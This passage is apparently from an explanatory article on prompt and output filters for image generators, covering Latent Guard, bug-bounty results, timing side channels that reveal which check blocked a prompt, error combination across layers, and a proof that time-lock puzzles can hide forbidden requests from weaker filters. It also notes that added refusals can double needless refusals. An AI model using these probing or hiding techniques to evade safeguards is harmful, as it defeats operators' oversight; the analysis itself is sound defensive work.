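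The figures for serious breaks are less certain. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the last design and five in 569,000 on the cascade. If both designs had the cascade's rate, attackers would find one break or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The guarded model and the terms of the bounty also changed between tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got answers to all eight questions on the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

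### Latent Guard, a blocklist of concepts

A concept check keeps the list but compares meanings instead of characters. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Latent Guard*, a paper from the 2024 computer-vision conference ECCV, describe one for image generators. With dogs in place of their harmful concepts, it works like this:

1. A language model writes a prompt containing a listed concept, such as "a boy hugs a dog", and a harmless twin, such as "a boy hugs a pillow".
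2. The image model's text encoder turns the concept and both prompts into vectors, one for each token. Training doesn't change the encoder.
3. A small added layer combines the vectors of each prompt into one embedding, giving more weight to tokens that are relevant to the concept.
4. Training adjusts this layer so that the embedding of "a boy hugs a dog" moves toward that of "dog", while the twin and other unrelated prompts move away.
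5. In use, the filter calculates an embedding of each new prompt relative to every listed concept. It blocks the prompt if any of them is close enough to its concept by cosine similarity.

For a concept with one token, the weight of token i in step 3 is:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The layer calculates q from the concept and kᵢ from the token, and d is the number of values in each. If the concept is "dog" and the tokens of "a puppy sleeping" score 0, 3 and 1, their weights are about 4%, 84% and 11%, so "puppy" contributes most to the embedding. The real system does this 16 times in parallel with different learned values.

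Training took about half an hour on one graphics card. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took around 1 millisecond, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model in the same tests. To add a concept, an operator only has to calculate its embedding and store it.

The researchers built a test collection from 723 harmful concepts, training on 578 and keeping 145 for testing only. They tested prompts that contained the listed word, prompts with a synonym instead, and "adversarial" prompts in which a search program had replaced the word with text that the encoder treated as equivalent. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would score 0.5. These are the shares that each method judged correctly:

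| Test | Word list, substring matching | Language model, no list | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word | 0.805 | 0.747 | 0.868 |
| Synonym | 0.549 | 0.764 | 0.828 |
| Adversarial | 0.587 | 0.867 | 0.829 |
| Listed word, new concepts | 0.895 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| Synonym, new concepts | 0.482 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
| Adversarial, new concepts | 0.494 | 0.862 | 0.819 |

The word list did little better than guessing on synonyms, and on synonyms for new concepts it did worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 0.482. If a filter catches a share c of forbidden prompts and wrongly blocks a share w of harmless ones, its accuracy here is (c + 1 − w) / 2. So w was 3.6 percentage points higher than c, which means the list wrongly blocked at least 3.6% of the harmless prompts. But the list had the highest score of all when prompts contained the exact words of the new concepts.

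Latent Guard's results depend on both its trained layer and the harmless twins. Comparing prompts and concepts directly with a standard encoder, without the trained layer, scored only 0.557 on synonyms. When the twins were removed, the chance that a forbidden prompt ranked as more suspicious than a harmless one fell from 91% to 61% on synonyms.

An accuracy of 0.824 would be poor in a working service. If Latent Guard made errors equally often on forbidden and allowed prompts, and 1 prompt in 1,000 broke the rule, only about 1 in 200 of the prompts it blocked would be forbidden. Ordinary prompts should be easier to classify than harmless ones written to resemble forbidden prompts. An operator could also choose a stricter threshold, but the paper doesn't report results at such a threshold.

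Latent Guard still depends on someone choosing its list of concepts. On a separate collection of unsafe prompts, its accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.600 when the researchers removed half the list. The adversarial prompts were a fixed set aimed at the encoder, not at Latent Guard, so the test doesn't show how Latent Guard would perform against an adversarial search that adapts to it. The comparison with a language model is dated, because the 2024 tests used a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

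### Language models and output checks

A language model can apply a written rule that would be very hard to turn into a list, such as "allow dogs in historical paintings". It can also explain a refusal in ordinary words, though that explanation is also generated and may not match the actual cause.

Rewriting is gentler than refusing but less predictable. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's rewriting cut harm scores by a median of 84% but a mean of 64%, so some prompts kept much more of their original content than others. Users may also be puzzled when the picture doesn't match their request. Showing them the rewritten prompt would explain the mismatch, but the researchers recommend hiding it because outsiders can use it to study the filter. For a mild rule, confusing honest users seems a bigger problem than letting outsiders study the filter.

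An output check has the best evidence because it examines the output itself, which is what the rule restricts. How much this helps depends on the rule. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with a language model's policy check combined with checks on the input and the picture. A forbidden image reached the user for 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 2.86% of the prompts about wrongdoing. The difference could be due to chance, since some categories were small. Still, nudity is visible in a picture, whereas a picture's usefulness for a crime depends partly on what someone does with it.

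### What response times reveal about layers

Villa and colleagues found the second check behind DALL·E 2's blocklist by timing refusals. They alternated each of the 25 listed terms with its misspelled version, so that server load would affect both, and compared the median times. DALL·E 2 refused every correctly spelled term within 0.25 seconds and took longer than that to refuse every misspelled one. The fast refusals are consistent with a blocklist that runs first, and the slower ones with a check that needs more computation. Counting refusals would not have shown this difference, since DALL·E 2 refused both versions.

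DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 for DALL·E 2, which suggests either that the language model rewrote the prompt before any filter ran or that the first filter was slow. Most refusals came within 5 seconds, but a small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful picture to appear. The researchers attribute this cluster to a check on the finished image.

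Researchers timed ChatGPT's prompt rewriting and image drawing separately. A cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages almost perfectly in 362 trials. Errors that mentioned the content policy came before the cutoff, and a vaguer error about an "issue" came after it. This layout is inferred from outside the system, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

A person or program looking for a way past the checks can use response times to work out how far each prompt got, even if the refusal message never changes. Adding a random delay hides this poorly. Suppose the list blocks a prompt in 0.1 seconds, the image check takes 12, and the service adds a random delay of up to 10 seconds. After enough repeats, the shortest response time will approach 0.1 seconds for a prompt blocked by the list and 12 seconds for one blocked by the image check. Villa and colleagues propose delaying each refusal to match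 the time of a randomly chosen successful request. This better hides which check blocked the prompt, but someone whose prompt the list wrongly blocks would wait as long for the refusal as for a picture.

Their other suggestion is a rejection cache, a temporary list of prompts that any check has recently refused. The service looks there first, so it can refuse a repeated prompt quickly. This saves computing and prevents people from getting a prompt through by resubmitting it until a check misses it. Each entry expires after a set time, which limits the harm from a wrongful block. Changing one character gets a prompt past a cache that matches only exact text, but the new prompt still has to pass all the other checks.

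These timings are out of date. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its developer service on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reports that OpenAI planned to retire the separate DALL-E tool in ChatGPT on 30 August. OpenAI still offers image generation with newer models, and by November it was recommending GPT-Image-2.6 as the replacement for the model behind Images 2.0.

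### How the errors of two checks combine

Suppose a list misses 30% of forbidden requests and a second check misses 10%. If either can block a prompt, the service misses only what both miss:

share missed by both = share the list misses × share of those that the second check also misses

If the errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the 30% that the list missed, so the two together miss 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%. If all the second check's misses are among the list's, it misses a third of what the list missed, and the two together miss 0.30 × 1/3 = 10%. In that case the list stops nothing that the second check wouldn't stop alone. To find the real figure, an operator should test the second check on prompts that the list has missed, because its average miss rate over all prompts doesn't show how much the two checks' misses overlap.

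In OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, the prompt check missed 156 of 685 forbidden images, the image check missed 87, and both missed 27. Both would have missed about 20 if their errors were independent, and 87 if the errors overlapped completely. The two checks therefore failed on fairly different cases, probably because one analyzed text and the other analyzed images.

Wrongful blocks add up in the other direction. Take the earlier service with 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The list wrongly blocks 1% of permitted prompts and the second check 0.5%. "Overlapping" in this table means that all the second check's errors are also errors of the list:

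| Arrangement | Forbidden requests missed | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 300 | 9,990 |
| Second check alone | 100 | 4,995 |
| Either can block, independent errors | 30 | 14,935 |
| Either can block, overlapping errors | 100 | 9,990 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 370 | 50 |
| Both must agree, overlapping errors | 300 | 4,995 |

As the second and third rows show, adding this list to a service that already has the second check stops 70 more forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 9,940 more permitted ones, or 142 for each request stopped. An operator who would accept only 20 wrongly blocked requests for each one stopped should drop most of the list and keep the entries that are nearly always right. Extra layers cause this problem in real systems too. For example, GPT-4o's added refusals more than doubled the number of needless refusals.

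The last two rows describe a cascade, in which the second check runs only on prompts the first has flagged. Blocking only when both checks flag a prompt nearly eliminates wrongful blocks if their errors are independent, but any attack the first check misses gets through. Cunningham and colleagues could use a cascade because they set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A word list is a bad first stage because it misses attacks that don't use the listed words. An operator can send matches on "boxer" to a slower check, but that check should also run on prompts with no match.

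The best check to pair with another is one that makes different mistakes, even if it is weaker on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and that the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks. All these calculations describe a fixed set of prompts, though. Someone who adapts to refusals will look for prompts that every layer misses, so the 3% doesn't predict how often they will succeed.

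### A proof about filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have no reliable prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers.

A standard puzzle starts with a number r, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n, then repeats this t times. The answer is:

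r^(2ᵗ) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors, so a solver has to do all t squarings in order.

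The proof uses the puzzle to hide a request:

1. Start with a program that writes varied, harmless prompts by making random choices.
2. Replace the random choices with a puzzle and a forbidden request encrypted with the puzzle's answer. Both look random, so the result might be "a park bench at dawn".
3. The model works backwards from the words to the choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
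4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The result covers filters with much more computing time if the model and the user share a secret key, or if the model has a public key. These versions require only common assumptions about encryption. Ball and colleagues also extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts, assuming a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting. A separate theorem covers output filters, including some with more computing time than the model.

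The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that a model in use behaves this way. The researchers acknowledge that their model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter stops everything. But an ordinary image generator can't do a long series of exact squarings on a hidden number, and the proof gives no estimate of how many real prompts would get past a filter.

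Two other conditions limit how far these results apply to an image service. The main theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, but a service can check prompts with a language model that understands text better than its image generator does. The output theorem applies only to harm that is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to detect, and a dog on a sofa is usually easy to detect.

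The results cover filters without access to the model's internals. A probe like Anthropic's uses the numbers the model computes internally, so the theorems don't rule it out, but they don't show that it would work against such a model either.

### Where a list is the better tool

Lists work well for exact names. A classifier trained before an election may not recognise the new president's name as that of a head of state. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue for checks that an operator can update without retraining. If a rule bans requests for pictures of a particular person by name, the operator can list the full name and its common spellings the same day. The list won't stop prompts that describe the person without naming them, so those still require a check on the generated picture.

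A list also works for known strings whose meaning depends on an agreement between people, such as a web address or a small group's invented code word. A classifier can't infer the meaning of a code word like "ZQ-47" from its spelling, and its training data may contain no examples. Long, odd strings have almost no innocent uses, so listing them rarely blocks harmless prompts.

A blocklist is also useful for urgent fixes. Suppose someone posts a prompt on a Friday evening that gets dogs past every check. Other people will copy it exactly, and in SneakyPrompt's tests a reused prompt got past a text filter every time. The operator can block the whole string within minutes, while retraining a classifier might take days. The entry should have an expiry date, because it won't catch reworded versions and becomes clutter once the operator has fixed the other checks.

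Finally, some rules are about the words themselves. A service that prints messages on greeting cards may forbid certain insults. The filter can then compare the list with the exact text the customer wants printed, so nobody has to predict what a model will draw.
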